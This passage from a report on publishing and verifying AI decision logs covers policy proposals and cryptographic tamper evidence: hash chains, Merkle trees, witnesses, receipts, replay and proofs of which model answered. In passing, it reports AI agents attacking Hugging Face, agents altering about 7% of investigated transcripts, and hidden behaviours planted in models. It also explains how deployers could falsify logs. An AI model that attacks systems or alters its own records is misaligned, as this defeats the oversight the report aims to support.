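Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, but the November elections gave the Democrats majorities in both chambers from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 1 December 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, and would require more incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement.

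Two Democratic and two Republican senators announced a disclosure bill on 24 September 2026. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reports that the FTC would enforce the bill's requirements against certain AI companies. Any of these bills that Congress doesn't pass before its new members take their seats in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

### The closest thing to public release

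The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires social media and other online platforms to publish records of individual decisions. A platform that removes or restricts a user's post must write a statement of its reasons, including any use of automated tools in the decision. All but the smallest companies must also send each statement, with personal data removed, to a public database, which contains billions of entries.

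This shows that publishing decisions one by one is practical at scale. But the entries are not logs, because the platform writes each one after it has made the decision, largely by choosing from standard categories. An entry doesn't contain the model's version, instructions or output, so a false statement of reasons would look much like a true one.

People can use freedom-of-information laws to obtain raw records, and some have obtained officials' conversations with chatbots this way. These laws apply mainly to public bodies and only when someone requests the records, so the requester has to know that there is something to ask for.

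Current law mostly requires retention, inspection and summaries. Raw AI records reach the public mainly through individual lawsuits and information requests.

### Proposals that go further

The simplest extension would apply to governments. A statute could make every prompt that a public body writes to help it make decisions, and every answer it relies on, a public record that the body must publish without waiting for a request. Anyone could then have read DOGE's instructions to ChatGPT soon after the terminations. The agency would not have had to publish the applicants' files, because the prompt alone shows what staff asked the model to look for. In a case like Adé's, however, the useful evidence is in her own documents and the text the model wrote about her, so it would be sensible to publish the standing instructions and give the rest to her.

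A second idea is a register of every AI system that makes or shapes important decisions, whoever runs it. The EU database is a partial version. Another is the inventory of high-risk automated decision systems in California's state agencies, which existing law requires the state's Department of Technology to keep, according to CalMatters' *SB 813*. The inventory depends on what the agencies choose to report. In the first round they reported no high-risk systems, although the state's prison department uses software to score prisoners' risk of reoffending. A register works better when it draws on purchasing records or another source besides the agencies' own opinion of what is risky. Even a good register contains no logs, but journalists and defence lawyers can use it to identify which logs to request.

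Companies could also publish each system's system prompt and a specification, which is a document describing how the system should behave. OpenAI publishes a specification for its models, and xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts in 2025 after an unauthorised change to them. With a specification, an outsider who sees strange behaviour can tell whether the company intended it. If a bank publishes instructions for its chatbot to recommend the cheapest suitable mortgage, but the chatbot keeps recommending the most profitable one, either the bank has published the wrong instructions or the model isn't following them.

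Readers can't confirm that a published prompt is the one in use. They also can't confirm which version of a model is running, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Two customers who use a model of the same name a day apart may be using different systems. Makers of ordinary software can partly solve this problem by publishing a list of a program's components with a fingerprint for each, so that anyone can check whether two copies match.

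A proposal from 2026 would bring this practice to AI models in three steps:

- The developer publishes a fingerprint of every version it deploys, as part of the version's name.
- When the developer runs the safety tests that it reports to the public, protected hardware records them in full, including complete transcripts and fingerprints of the inputs.
- The developer deposits an exact copy of the model with a third party, who releases it under conditions fixed in advance. For example, the release might come once freely available models have overtaken it on every risk that the developer tracks. Anyone can then check the fingerprint and repeat the tests.

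The delay in the third step is meant to reduce the danger of releasing a powerful model. It also means that a false test report might stand for years before the public could disprove it. Cryptographic proofs could shorten the wait by showing that a particular model produced a particular answer, without revealing the model.

The three steps address the developer's claims about its model. A deployer could use a model with a valid fingerprint and still keep only the conversations that favour the deployer, or claim that an officer had checked a summary that nobody read. The proposal would therefore work best alongside a publication duty on deployers, and the bills in Congress contain almost nothing of that kind.

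### The burden on small developers

A common objection to all these duties is that they cost small companies more, relative to their size, than large ones. A start-up with ten employees needs much the same legal advice and logging design as a company with ten thousand. Even proving that logs are retained can be hard. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often lack proof that the policies cover their AI systems and that someone knows how to retrieve the logs.

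Outside scrutiny can cost even more. In 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to the article on Senator McNerney's site, the investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. A small developer could not pay that much for each serious incident.

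Logging can be cheap, as Ojewale and colleagues' prototype suggests, but publishing transcripts costs much more because someone has to remove names, medical details and passwords from each one. A small company without a privacy team is more likely to miss some of these details.

Legislators usually use size thresholds to limit the burden on smaller companies. SB 53 puts its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the June 2026 draft in Congress used the same figure. Anthropic, which would be covered under either, proposed a lower threshold in July 2025 of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or equipment. The AI Act does not exempt small providers from logging, but it offers them simpler paperwork, and the Omnibus has extended the Act's support for small firms to somewhat larger ones.

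Revenue thresholds answer the objection well for frontier developers, since a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety plan. But they exempt a young company that trains a very capable model before it earns much.

Revenue is a poor measure of a deployer's power. The police department in Frederick, Colorado is small, but an arrest there matters as much to the person arrested as one in Los Angeles. A better threshold would depend on how seriously a decision can affect someone, which is roughly how the EU decides which systems must keep logs. The law could require every organisation that makes decisions above that threshold to keep records, but require only public bodies and the largest companies to publish them. Small public bodies could leave much of the work to their suppliers. A police force, for example, could easily publish a version of Draft One's usage report.

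## How a log is made tamper-evident

The standard technique for making a log tamper-evident requires its owner to publish a short fingerprint of the log. The owner can still edit the log afterward, but the edited version will no longer match the fingerprint. Cryptographers call the fingerprint a commitment because it binds the owner to a record without revealing what the record contains.

### Hashes and hash chains

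A cryptographic hash function is a calculation that turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called the text's hash. SHA-256, one of the most common, produces 32 bytes, which programmers usually write as 64 letters and digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone who has the text can repeat the calculation and get the same hash.

With a good hash function, nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share a hash. A bank that has published the hash of a chatbot's answer therefore can't replace the answer with a more convenient one that has the same hash. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) points out that hashes also help to date documents. Nobody can make up a document to fit an existing hash, so a document whose hash was in Monday's newspaper must have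 existed by Monday.

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the record before it. Suppose the bank with the mortgage chatbot has a chain of eight records, and the manager softens the chatbot's advice in record 3. That record now has a different hash, which doesn't match the one stored in record 4. She can update the hash in record 4, but that changes record 4's own hash, so it no longer matches the one stored in record 5, and so on through record 8.

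But she can correct them all. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library, reports chaining about 44,600 events per second on a single processor core. At that speed, a forger could rebuild a chain of a million entries in under half a minute. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents may do, also uses a hash chain, and acknowledges that an outsider can detect a complete rewrite only by comparing the chain with a hash stored elsewhere.

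A careless forger might also get away with changing the last entry, because no later entry refers to it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain exposed the changes at every position except the end of the log.

### A Merkle tree with eight records

Checking one old record against the latest hash in a chain means following every link in between. A Merkle tree needs far fewer steps. The bank hashes each of its eight records, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this with the new hashes until only one remains, called the root.

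```
                    root
             /                \
         H1234                H5678
        /     \              /     \
      H12     H34          H56     H78
     /  \    /  \         /  \    /  \
    H1  H2  H3  H4       H5  H6  H7  H8
```

Here H3 is the hash of record 3, and H34 is the hash of H3 and H4 joined. The bank publishes the root, and other people save copies of it. Later the manager edits record 3. When the customer complains, the bank gives her lawyer the edited record and three sibling hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The lawyer makes four calculations.

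1. She hashes the record the bank gave her. The result should be H3, but because of the edit it is something else.
2. She joins that result to H4 and hashes the pair, which gives a wrong value for H34.
3. She puts H12 in front and hashes again, which gives a wrong value for H1234.
4. She adds H5678 and hashes once more. The answer differs from the published root, so this is not the record the bank committed to.

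The bank could send the lawyer false sibling hashes, but to hide the edit, those hashes would have to lead from the edited record to the published root. The bank would then need to find two different inputs with the same hash, which the hash function makes impractical. The lawyer can check the record without the other seven.

The lawyer now knows that the record changed, but not what it originally said. If the bank had given the customer an exact copy of the original record and its three hashes at the time, as a receipt, she could also prove the original wording.

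Real logs need a little more care. The person checking has to know which side each sibling hash goes on. And a forger might try to pass off a pair of hashes as if it were a record. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling (2021), in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, prevent this by putting a different byte in front of each kind of input:

- hash of a record = HASH(0 followed by the record)
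- hash of a pair = HASH(1 followed by the left hash and the right hash)

The proof grows very slowly as records are added, because each additional hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Three hashes are enough for eight records, and ten are enough for 1,024. A bank with about a million records can use 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, to prove that one of them is in the tree.

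### Inclusion and consistency proofs

The sibling hashes for a record form an inclusion proof, which shows that the record is in the tree with a particular root. With this check, nobody can pass off an altered or invented record as one that was in the log when the bank published that root. For example, a manager who backdates an approval by three months could not produce a proof that links it to a root from that time.

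A consistency proof shows that the later version of a growing log starts with all the records of the earlier one, unchanged and in the same order. If the bank published one root after four records (H1234) and another after eight, the proof is the single hash H5678. Anyone can join H1234 and H5678, hash the result and check that it matches the later root. Other pairs of log sizes can need a few more hashes, but a log of about a million records needs at most 21.

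This means the bank can only add new records at the end. It cannot edit, delete or reorder the records it has already committed to, or insert anything among them.

In Certificate Transparency, the log's operator signs each root together with the time and the number of entries. If a bank logged its AI conversations this way, an examiner could compare that number with the number of conversations a manager handed over, and so catch a manager who shared only the favourable ones. This would work only if every conversation had reached the log.

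### Split views and witnesses

The bank could also show different logs to different people, which engineers call a split view. It might show the regulator the log with the original record 3 and the customer's lawyer the log with the edited version. Each log has its own root, and the proofs within each log are valid, so the regulator and the lawyer would discover the trick only by comparing roots.

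Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator can do this, and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. That is awkward if the operator is the organisation under suspicion. When Bindschaedler and colleagues made ten forked copies of a log, neither the hash chain nor the Merkle tree revealed any of them, because each copy was internally consistent. Comparing the copies with roots published elsewhere exposed all ten.

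One remedy is to publish the root where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper or on a public blockchain. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), an expired proposal to an internet standards body, recommends this so that an operator can't rebuild the whole log with different contents.

Another is to use witnesses, which are independent organisations that each store the last root they saw from a log. The bank sends each new root to the witness with a consistency proof. If the proof is correct, the witness signs the root, and the regulator and the lawyer accept only roots with enough of these signatures. An honest witness that has signed a root from the regulator's version won't sign one from the lawyer's, because no consistency proof can connect the two. Witnesses don't need to see any records, so they are cheap to run and learn nothing about the bank's customers.

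The number of signatures required determines how many witnesses must cheat for the bank to get two versions of the log signed. If there are five witnesses and two signatures are enough, none has to cheat, because the bank can take one version to two witnesses and the other to two different ones. If it needs three, at least one witness has to sign both versions, so one dishonest witness can be enough. If it needs four, at least three have to cheat, but the bank can't publish anything when two are offline. None of these requirements helps if the bank chooses and pays all five witnesses.

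### From newspaper notices to AI models

*How to time-stamp a digital document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes two ways to date a digital file, which, unlike paper, can be altered without leaving a trace. In the first, a time-stamping service runs a hash chain. In the second, several of the service's clients sign and date the document's hash. The hash determines which clients sign, so the person submitting the document can't choose friends to sign it.

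A year later the two of them and Dave Bayer replaced the chain with a tree, a structure Merkle had used in 1980 for a directory of encryption keys. They suggested printing each day's root in newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places would preserve on microfilm.

Others then applied the method to computer logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, traces this history through two pairs of researchers. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey protected a computer's log entries from an intruder who breaks in after they are written, and Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach worked out efficient tree structures for logs. Schneier and Kelsey's method can't stop an intruder who controls the machine from adding false entries, and that limit still applies.

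Certificate Transparency brought such logs to the web. A browser recognises a website by its certificate, a signed file from a company called a certificate authority. Someone with a false certificate can impersonate a website, and the real owner had no good way of finding out that the certificate existed. Certificate Transparency was a response to this problem after hackers broke into one authority, DigiNotar, in 2011. An authority submits each certificate to public logs, and each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a fixed time. Browsers can refuse certificates that come without these promises, and website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never requested. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they may or may not have made authorities more careful.

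Software developers adopted the same design. *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a public log with the hash of every published package for the Go programming language. An attacker who releases a malicious package can't hide its entry. Sigstore, a similar project for open-source software, began after the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds.

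*Transparency Logs*, transparency.dev's guide for people who build these logs, explains that they differ in who can spot a false entry. Anyone can check that the Go log never has two hashes for the same version of a package, but only a website's owner can tell whether a certificate for it is false. A log of AI decisions would be more like the certificate log, because a stranger could check every hash in Kémy Adé's immigration file without noticing that the duties were wrong.

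*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) extends Sigstore to AI models that anyone can download. The developer hashes the model's files, signs the hash and enters it in Sigstore's public log. People who download the model can then check that they have the same files as everyone else.

### What it costs

Meiklejohn and colleagues found that most of the time needed to sign a model goes to reading and hashing its files. On a powerful server, hashing and signing took 1.4 seconds for a small model, gemma-2b, and about 32 minutes for Llama-3.1-405B, whose files take up 2,276 gigabytes. The signature and log entry took about half a second in each case. A developer that could train such a model has the computing power to do this. Persuading developers to sign their models may be harder, since fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the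 site's earlier signing feature.

*Agent Flight Recorder*, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, deals with what an agent does after someone has put it to use. For each action it records:

- what the model proposed to do
- which safety rules the software checked, and who approved the action
- what actually ran, and what it changed
- which documents and software versions were involved
- which other agent, if any, had asked for it

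It leaves out the chain of thought on purpose. The researchers argue that this text varies between models and raises privacy and property concerns, and that providers may forbid customers to log it.

The software chains the records, builds a Merkle tree for every hundred of them, and puts the tree's 32-byte root on a public blockchain. Each root also depends on the one before it, so a missing batch would be noticeable. In tests on simulated agents, recording an event typically took 47.6 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for an ordinary log. About one event in a hundred took far longer, up to about 30 milliseconds, because it completed a batch.

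The researchers estimate that publishing the roots for 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a low-fee network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. They measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices. At the low-fee rate, a bank whose chatbot logged a million events a day would pay about $23 and store about half a gigabyte daily.

Larger batches are cheaper, but they give a forger more time, because someone who controls the computer can rewrite a record until the batch's root is public. With one event per second and batches of a hundred, the forger has up to 100 seconds. Batches of ten reduce that to ten seconds but raise the cost to about $23 per 100,000 events.

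These figures are good evidence that cost is no obstacle to tamper-evident logging, even though the only real agent runs in the tests were five coding tasks with 38 events in total. The case for a blockchain is weaker. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one when the parties haven't agreed in advance on a neutral organisation to hold the roots. Otherwise, they accept that an ordinary public log or a time-stamping service may be simpler and cheaper. A law on AI records could name such an organisation, or a set of witnesses.

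Some designs don't address a dishonest deployer. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that signs each request a model sends to other software and records the accepted ones in a Merkle tree. Checking a request took at most 9.4 milliseconds, even on small devices. But the paper doesn't cover attacks by compromised auditors or by insiders, who would include the deployer.

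### Public roots and private records

The bank published one hash and none of its customers' conversations. In *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, Balan, Learney and Wood (2025) say a secure commitment must be binding, so that its author can't later claim to have committed to something else, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the contents.

A plain hash is binding, but it doesn't hide a text well if the text is easy to guess. If the NEH had published a hash of each bare yes or no that ChatGPT gave about its grants, a reader could have hashed "Yes" and "No" and seen which one matched. A Merkle tree can leak information in the same way, because the customer's lawyer receives H4, the hash of another customer's record, as part of her proof. The usual solution is to add a long random number to each record before hashing it. The bank keeps the number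 with the record and discloses both.

Canada's immigration department could therefore publish one root a day without publishing any applicant's file. It could give Adé's records to her lawyer in private, with an inclusion proof, and he could check that nobody had rewritten them after she complained. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose something similar for training data. A developer would commit to its data before any dispute, and could later prove whether a particular book was in it without revealing the rest.

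Tamper evidence is therefore a reason to publish a log's roots, but publishing the log itself needs a different justification, such as the chance that a reader nobody chose will notice something.

A public root is of little use, though, unless someone is also required to keep the records and produce them. If the bank deletes the conversations, the root still proves that it once had a log, but nobody can recover the contents from a hash. Deleting content for privacy needn't break the log. In *aiAuthZ*, the software erases the content of old entries but keeps their hashes and adds an entry recording the erasure, so the rest of the chain can still pass its checks.

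### What a matching root leaves unproved

The manager doesn't have to edit the record if it is false from the start. As transparency.dev warns, "Lies can also be recorded in logs." The manager could have the software log "this mortgage may suit you" whenever the chatbot tells a customer "this mortgage suits you." The false text would enter the tree, and every later proof would succeed.

She could also turn off logging for certain customers. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, distinguishes a log's integrity, which hashes and signatures can establish, from its completeness, which they can't. Testing completeness requires a record from another source, such as a mail server that every outgoing email has to pass through. Kamimura claims that inclusion and consistency proofs together can expose selective omission. That is true of records the bank removes after committing to them,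 but not of records that never reached the log.

The hashes also can't confirm which model produced an answer. If the log lists an expensive model, a matching root shows only that nobody has changed the name since it was logged. Balan and colleagues point out that the company may be running a cheaper one. Someone who uses the model over the internet couldn't detect this with a signed fingerprint like those in Sigstore, because she never receives the model files to compare with it.

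## Whether a log is complete, true and from the stated model

The bank's manager can publish a valid root every day for a log with false or missing entries. To catch her, an outsider needs evidence besides the log, such as a second record of the same conversations or a way to rerun the model.

### Is anything missing?

The simplest safeguard is to number each conversation when it begins, before anyone knows whether the answer will embarrass the bank. But the bank assigns the numbers, so it can hide a deletion by renumbering the log before it publishes the root. Renumbering is much riskier once customers have copies of the numbers.

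A customer could get her copy in a receipt, a short file that the bank's server signs with the bank's key and sends with each answer. It would contain the conversation's number, the time, and hashes of the question and answer. Guan (2026), in *AEX*, describes similar receipts that existing AI services could add without changing how they work. These services often send an answer in pieces while the model is still producing it. AEX numbers the pieces and chains their hashes, so the customer's software can detect missing, altered or out-of-order pieces and answers that break off early. The customer can also require a receipt, in which case a service that can't sign one should return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Guan has tested AEX only on a simulated service.

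Suppose a consumer group collects 1,000 receipts from the bank's customers and asks the bank to prove that each conversation is in its log. The bank can do this for 990 of them.

1. The group checks the signatures on the other ten receipts. If they are valid, and nobody has stolen the bank's key, the bank gave those ten answers. Its claim to log every conversation is false, and a single missing entry would have been enough to show it.
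2. The group looks up the ten numbers in the log. Gaps mean that someone removed the entries or that the software never wrote them. If other conversations now have those numbers, someone has probably renumbered the log, which is harder to explain as an accident.
3. The group looks for a pattern. Ten complaints about unsuitable mortgages suggest that someone picked them. Ten unrelated conversations from the same busy minute suggest a fault.

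A fault could well explain missing log entries. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) tested a system in which several processes wrote to one log at the same time, and found that 9.66% of entries disappeared silently with two processes and 31.32% with eight. A bank could therefore lose 1% of its entries without any dishonesty.

The group also can't conclude that 1% of the whole log is missing. The true share may be lower, because people with a grievance are more likely to keep a receipt, or higher, if the bank guessed who would keep receipts and left out other people's conversations.

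*Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for receipts that cover the actions of AI agents, points out that someone who requests all the entries about her from a log can't tell whether the operator has left some out. She can download the whole log and search it herself, or the receipts can go to several independent logs, whose operators would all have to collude to hide a receipt. The risk of omission is a reason to publish the hash of every entry as well as the root, because customers could then look for their own entries without reading anyone else's conversation.

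Receipts wouldn't have helped Kémy Adé, who never dealt directly with the system that processed her application. For decisions like hers, someone has to compare the log with another record of the same events. For example, the immigration department could print a log number on every decision letter, and an auditor could check the letters against the log.

Zhao works through such a comparison for an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The auditor has three logs, written separately by the agent, the server that grants permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through. One email reached an outside address without the server's permission, which makes the firm's claim false even if other records are missing. For another email, the server's log is missing for the relevant hour, and Zhao calls the result "undecidable". To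 support the firm's claim, the auditor would have to match every email the gateway delivered against the other logs. A dishonest deployer would rather have an undecidable result than a proven violation, so a law on AI logs would need a penalty for losing records.

The comparison covers only actions that have to pass through the second system. An official who pastes a file into a chatbot on his own phone leaves no entry in either record.

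### Is the entry true?

A log entry can be accurate and still leave out what an investigator needs. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an agent queries a database, and the log records that it did so but not the search terms or the results. Zhao found a similar gap in a draft internet standard for AI agents. The draft's minimum fields include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient of an email.

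A false entry is worse than a missing one, and the AI system itself can write it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts investigators evaluated from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI.

The remedy is for a separate component to record the agent's actions on a machine that the agent has no permission to write to. This component should observe each action directly, without relying on the agent's description. In Zhao's example, the mail gateway computes the hash of each attachment it delivers, so the auditor can compare it with the hash in the agent's log. *Notarized Agents* moves the recording further from the agent, to the organisation that receives the agent's request. If an agent places an order with a shop, the shop signs the receipt.

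A separate recorder protects the log from the AI system, but not from the people who own the recorder. The bank's manager may well have an administrator's password that would let her alter the log. A customer's receipt limits what the manager can change undetected, because it contains the hash of the words the customer saw. If the log has "may suit you" and the customer saw "suits you", the hashes differ.

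When nobody outside the deployer receives the model's text, another organisation has to keep the second log. If a government department uses a model on a provider's servers, the provider can log the same requests, and the two would have to collude to falsify both logs. A department that runs its own model has no provider to keep a second log.

Human approvals are the hardest entries to test because, as Zhao acknowledges, no record can establish what the approver understood. A recorder can show, for example, that an officer opened a file for nine seconds before approving it, which would suggest a cursory review.

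### Which model answered?

The model named in the log may not be the one that answered. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider can save money without telling customers. The provider can use a smaller model, round the model's numbers more coarsely, skip some of the calculation, ignore the earlier part of a long conversation or reuse an old answer.

Guan cites an audit of "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. About 46% of those tested failed an identity check, and 187 research papers had used such services. The audit shows that researchers can use the wrong model without noticing, though it doesn't show that official providers also misstate which model they serve.

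Outsiders have five main ways to check a model's identity.

| Method | How it works | What the outsider must trust | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hash | The provider publishes a hash of the model's files | For a remote service, the provider's word that it runs those files | Models that anyone can download |
| Behavioural test | A tester compares a service's answers with those of a known copy | Whoever supplied the known copy | Researchers' tests of live services |
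| Replay | An auditor runs the model again on the logged input | The auditor, who needs access to the model | Research tests |
| Attested hardware | A chip signs a statement of which program it is running | The chipmaker, and whoever guards the machine | Commercial services |
| Proof of computation | The provider proves mathematically that a particular model gave the answer | The mathematics and the checking software | Research tests and early products |

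*One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a behavioural test that uses answers one token long. A token is a word or piece of a word, the unit a language model reads and writes. The tester asks a trusted copy of the model the same questions many times, records how often it gives each answer, and compares these frequencies with those of the suspect service. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) notes that tests of this kind don't need the model owner's cooperation, whereas a hidden mark has to be put into the model in advance.

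Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, object that such tests usually need many queries and that a provider can defeat them by swapping models at random. The tests also examine only the current service, so they can't establish which model wrote an answer six months ago.

### Replaying an answer

If the log contains the exact input, the model version and the settings, an auditor with a copy of the model can test an old answer by running the input again and comparing the result with the logged output. This would expose an edited answer or a substituted model.

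The second run often differs from the first, even when everyone is honest, because most services choose each token partly at random. They can solve this by logging the seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices.

Rounding is harder to deal with. A computer rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds up to 1,010.

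The way a chip splits up an AI model's long sums depends on the type of chip, the software version and how many requests it is processing at once. Different splits can give slightly different results, which can change the token the model picks when two have nearly equal scores. Everything after that token may then differ too.

Engineers can make the calculation deterministic, meaning exactly repeatable, by fixing the conditions it runs under, including the order of additions. Researchers have reproduced outputs bit for bit this way, and have used an ordinary processor to predict what several generations of Nvidia chips would compute. The AI company Thinking Machines reports that deterministic software added about 5% overhead in training. The overhead could be higher for a service with millions of users.

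*DiFR* (2025) describes a test that tolerates rounding. The auditor replays the text with the same seed and measures how far the provider's tokens depart from the expected ones. The test reliably detects a wrongly configured model in batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, but the result applies to the whole batch, so it couldn't settle a dispute about one short answer. A second version compares the model's internal values and can detect small rounding changes from a single token.

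Replaying a log requires access to the model, which most companies keep secret, so a customer would depend on an auditor or regulator to do it. The provider would also have to keep every retired version of the model for as long as anyone might dispute its answers.

### Attested hardware and proofs

Some processors have a protected area, called an enclave or trusted execution environment, that is meant to keep out even the computer's owner. The chip produces a statement about the program inside and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% for this on Nvidia's H100 chip.

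Apple has run a commercial service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. An iPhone sends a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log. But Apple both designs the chips and runs the service, so the attestation is less reassuring to someone who distrusts Apple.

Song objects that attestation makes customers depend on the chipmaker's keys and software and ties the service to particular chips. Physical access is another weakness. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, a company blog post, the protection Nvidia claims for the H100 does not cover sophisticated physical attacks. That matters a great deal if the organisation under suspicion owns the building where the chip is.

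A zero-knowledge proof shows that an answer came from a committed model, without revealing the model or requiring trust in a chip. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. Song reports that FlashProve, the most efficient earlier system Song knows of, takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary fast server needs to pass text through the model.

Proofs are getting faster to produce. *Sable* (2026) reports a proving time per token and per parameter (a number the model learns in training) that is 40 to 64 times shorter than that of zkLLM, a 2024 system. Part of the gain comes from a faster chip. At that speed, a proof covering 1,000 tokens would take roughly 15 to 24 seconds for a model with 32 billion parameters. But *Sable* doesn't yet hide the parameters, so a company with a secret model couldn't safely use it.

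Most of these systems prove the calculation for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, while the service itself uses rounded fractions. On a long text the two versions can give different outputs, and then even an honest provider can't prove the output it gave.

Song's own design checks random samples of the calculation that the service actually ran, but at its default settings it accepts an answer even if just under half of the calculation was wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work to produce. In one test on a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, producing a proof took 450 seconds and checking it took about ten milliseconds.

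Published speeds in this field call for caution. The times in *NanoZK* (2026) for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, are projections from tests on smaller components. noze reports that, as of August 2026, outsiders could not re-run the benchmarks for Attestable, a commercial launch in this field.

### IMMACULATE and AFTUNE

Two systems from 2026 reduce the cost by checking only a sample of the work. IMMACULATE, by Guo and colleagues, assumes a provider that cheats to save money or to overcharge, and does so on at least 10% of requests. It works in four steps:

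1. The provider publishes a hash of its model.
2. With each answer, the provider records the scores behind the model's choice of every token and sends the user a hash of them.
3. An auditor sends questions while posing as an ordinary user, then reveals itself and demands a proof for those answers.
4. The provider runs a high-precision copy of the model again and makes it follow the same choices, so that the text can't diverge. A proof then shows how far the recorded scores are from the new ones. Honest rounding leaves small differences, and a cheaper model leaves large ones.

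Guo and colleagues tested this on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. When they replaced a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with an 8-billion-parameter one, checking a single answer exposed the swap 42% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of question. Coarser rounding was harder to catch, with a detection rate of 1.3% to 10.3% per answer. Even at a 1% detection rate, about 3,000 checks would give a 95% chance of catching a provider that cheats on a tenth of its requests. The researchers estimated fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 answers, but they extrapolated this statistically from tests on only thousands.

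The recording reduced the number of requests the service could handle by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer, which is practical only because so few answers need a proof.

Guo and colleagues describe IMMACULATE as working without trusted hardware, but their prototype produced its proofs in an Intel enclave. A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave but would take much more computation. An outsider relying on the system as tested must therefore trust Intel, and must also trust that the auditor is honest and that the provider can't recognise the auditor's questions.

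The bigger limitation here is that IMMACULATE assumes a provider cheats to save money. This excludes a provider willing to spend more to serve a different model, as a government with a political motive might be. A bank that secretly gave a differently trained model to one customer in a thousand would also cheat far too rarely for IMMACULATE's guarantees to apply.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, which assumes a more dangerous opponent. A customer pays a cloud company to retrain a model on the customer's data and then run it, but never sees the parameters. The company, or someone who has broken into it, may skip some of the training, substitute another model or plant a hidden behaviour, and may control everything outside the enclave.

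A language model calculates in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. AFTUNE divides the layers into blocks. The provider saves the values that pass between blocks and gives the customer their hashes, which commits the provider to those values before it knows which blocks the customer will pick. The customer later picks some blocks, and an enclave recalculates each one from its saved input and compares the result with the saved output. Because each block's input is the previous block's output, the checks form a chain that starts from the customer's data and the published hash of the original model.

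Jin and colleagues calculated most of the detection rates. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, checking 5% of the blocks would have a 99.3% chance of catching a provider that skipped half the training steps. Small, targeted changes are easier to hide. Checking half the blocks would have only a 50% to 75% chance of catching someone who altered a tenth of the parameters at a single step. The researchers also planted two known kinds of hidden behaviour in the model, and both were obvious when they checked the altered blocks.

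For language models, full retraining took 11% to 36% longer with AFTUNE, and generating answers took 4% to 15% longer. Checking a block from one answer took 6 to 27 seconds. The provider also had to store about 1 to 4 megabytes per request, which would come to 1 to 4 terabytes a day for a bank with a million daily requests.

AFTUNE requires the customer to trust the enclave, and it also restricts how the provider runs the model. With 16-bit numbers, rounding errors in honest runs were large enough to hide a deliberate change to an answer. Jin and colleagues therefore treat 32-bit numbers, which take up twice the memory, as the minimum for checking answers. Guo and colleagues treat 16-bit numbers as normal for an honest service, which means many providers would have to switch to 32-bit numbers before they could use AFTUNE to check answers.

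No one has reported a trial of either system in a commercial service. Laboratory tests of IMMACULATE used models with up to 70 billion parameters, and those of AFTUNE used language models with up to 14 billion.

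## Whether publication deters manipulation

Receipts, replays and proofs can help to catch a bank that has already tampered with its log. Supporters of public release hope for more than that. They expect the bank's manager to leave the log alone because she thinks someone would find out. Their argument has five premises:

1. The system records the relevant acts.
2. The deployer publishes the record.
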